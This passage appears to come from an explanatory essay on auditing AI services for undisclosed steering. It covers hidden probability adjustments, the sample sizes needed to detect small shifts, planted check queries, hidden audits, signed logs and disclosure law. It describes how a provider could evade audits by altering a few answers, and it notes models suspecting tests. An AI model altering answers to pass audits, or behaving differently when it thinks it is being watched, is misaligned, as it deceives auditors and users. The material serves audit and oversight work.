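Undisclosed adjustment of word probabilities is especially hard to trace. Camargo's formula, which multiplies each word's probability P(w) by exp(λs(w)), lets a deployer produce any other set of probabilities, Q(w), by setting

s(w) = (1/λ) × ln[Q(w)/P(w)]

because P(w) × exp(λs(w)) is then P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). The only restriction is that the adjustment can't produce a word to which the model gives zero probability.

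In the accident example, the adjustment lowered the probability of "disputed" from 60% to 20% and raised the probability of "known" from 40% to 80%. An outsider who collected a million answers from this system and a million from a model that learned the 20% and 80% in training still could not tell which system had the rule.

Hidden instructions are part of the text the model reads, so users can sometimes extract them. Adjusting the model's word probabilities leaves no such text, and the deployer can do it for some users or on some dates without changing the weights. Some companies already use this technique to watermark AI-written text.

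An auditor who has the weights can at least detect the difference. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the served system clearly departs from the bare model. But a system prompt, a retrieved document or a different version of the model could produce the same number.

If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can also compare them with how often the service chooses each token. Suppose it reports 40% for "known" but chooses that word in 80% of samples. If the sampling settings don't explain the gap, something must be changing the choice after the reported probabilities are calculated. The auditor would need records from inside the serving system to find out what.

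### How many answers does a small shift take?

Small adjustments are expensive to detect even when nobody hides them from the auditor. Suppose a normal system presents a regulation mainly as consumer protection in 50% of its answers and as a burden on business in the rest. The served system chooses consumer protection in 60%. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size), the number of answers needed from each system is

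n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

A slightly more careful formula gives roughly 390. Detecting a shift of 5 points instead of 10 takes about 1,560 answers from each system. If the auditor tests twenty topics and applies the Bonferroni correction, detecting even a 10-point shift takes about 730 answers per system on each topic, or about 29,000 in total. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to respect the providers' rules and avoid bot detection. At that rate, collecting the answers would take more than three weeks.

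Published audits face the same problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested many concepts, with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs for each, and could reliably detect only shifts of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more.

These calculations assume independent answers. If the 390 answers come from 39 wordings asked ten times each, and answers to the same wording correlate at 0.3, the effective sample size is only 390/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 105.

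How many times an audit should repeat each question depends on the questions. In a study of brand recommendations, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 for 250 different questions, but only 0.27 for five versions of one question, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot study instead of a fixed number of runs. The paper's first version did give fixed numbers, but Żatuchin withdrew them because they rested on synthetic data. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells such audits, but the advice to run a pilot still seems sensible.

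### Audits that hide which queries are tests

An auditor can make selective honesty riskier by planting check queries whose normal answers are already known, for example from an ordinary account. If the deployer changes its answer to one of them for the audit, the auditor can see the change. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where:

- n is the number of queries in the audit.
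- m is the number of those queries whose answers the provider alters.
- k is the number of planted check queries.
- q is the probability that the provider can't distinguish a check query from the rest and so can't avoid altering it.

Suppose an audit has 400 queries and 20 check queries, and the provider can't recognize any of the checks (q = 1). If it alters 40 answers, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it alters only 2, the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.

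A provider can sometimes pass an audit by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues consider a yes-or-no system that must treat two groups similarly, with 200 queries about each. Changing two answers for one group moves its rate of yes answers by 2/200, or one percentage point. If the gap between the groups is one point over the limit, the provider can therefore pass, and the change will probably go undetected.

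Their remedy is to hide the audit inside a larger set of questions:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which answers the auditor reads.

The provider can no longer correct only the answers that count. In the tests, this roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 20 check queries on one criminal-justice dataset, the chance rose from 37% to 60%.

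That improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. In the ordinary audit, the simulated provider removed half of the difference between the groups, which was just enough to pass. In the hidden audit, it had to remove the whole difference to meet its target of an 80% chance of passing, because it had no information about which answers the auditor would read. A provider willing to take more risk could alter fewer answers, and the improvement would be smaller.

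Godinot and colleagues tested classifiers, not chatbots. A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so one changed reply to a check query may be due to chance. An auditor would have to use questions with very stable answers or compare how often each answer appears. The provider also sees the whole candidate set, so it could behave well on all of it and steer on other queries.

### Comparing the remedies

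| Remedy | What it helps detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries drawn from real use | Different answers for auditors | Rare conditions |
| Unannounced repetition | Temporary good behaviour | Rules that never change |
| Access to weights | Knowledge that the answers hide | Prompts, filters and adjustments while serving |
| Logs of served configurations | Rules outside the weights | Slants learned in training |
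| Disclosure duties | Rules that a company has to declare | Rules that it conceals illegally |

Realistic queries make an audit much harder to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed signs of suspecting a test at most 2.6 times as often in simulations based on real traffic as in the traffic itself. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a related method that replays real sessions and adds a test question at the end. However, the provider usually holds the conversations, and if it supplies them to outside auditors, it knows which ones to watch for. Conversations donated by users would avoid this problem, but they may not be representative.

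Auditors can monitor a service continuously by running an inexpensive test for model changes and repeating the political questions, unannounced, when it detects one. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* needs only one output token per query and can detect a single step of further training, but the service has to return token probabilities. If the service returns only text, auditors can use the test from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

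Repeated random checks can also detect alterations that a single check would probably miss. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats a 1% chance of detecting each altered request as sufficient, because 300 independent checks of altered requests would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. The reported tests covered compressed and substituted models, so they don't show how well the method would detect a content rule.

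Auditors should keep some questions private and replace them regularly. In the AgentProv study, a small model trained to imitate a larger one passed on the questions used in training but failed on new ones. Auditors should also avoid accusing providers too quickly. In the same study, adding a system prompt to an unchanged model made one established identity test wrongly report a different model in 10 of 15 comparisons. AgentProv's own test, which compares the tools that models choose to use, made that mistake once.

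Logs are useful only if the provider can't rewrite them. Camargo proposes that the serving system sign a timestamped record containing hashes of its weights, rules, sampling settings and code. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the original does. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system of this type, which checks the downloaded weights and configuration against their hashes before it loads the model. *AEX* (2026) proposes simpler signed receipts for model APIs, but states that they do not prove which weights a provider used or that there was no hidden prompt.

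These remedies work best together. An auditor with the weights and a signed configuration can run the declared system independently and compare its answers with those ordinary accounts receive. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the provider has probably left something out of the declaration. If they agree, the auditor can read the declared rules and look for one that explains the anomaly. A signed record can't show whether a rule is fair, and it won't explain a slant that the model learned from its training data.

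Most companies have little reason to offer this access voluntarily, so the law may have to require it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only where they distort people's behaviour and meet the Act's conditions on harm. As Camargo points out, a slight change in wording may do no measurable harm to any one person, even if it reaches millions. Disclosure rules avoid this problem because a regulator need not prove harm. Camargo suggests modelling them on the transparency rules for recommendation systems in the EU's Digital Services Act and on the FTC's guidance on paid endorsements. If companies had to declare their content rules, they could still lie, but a leaked prompt or a mismatched log would be evidence of a violation, even if nobody could show how the rule affected users.
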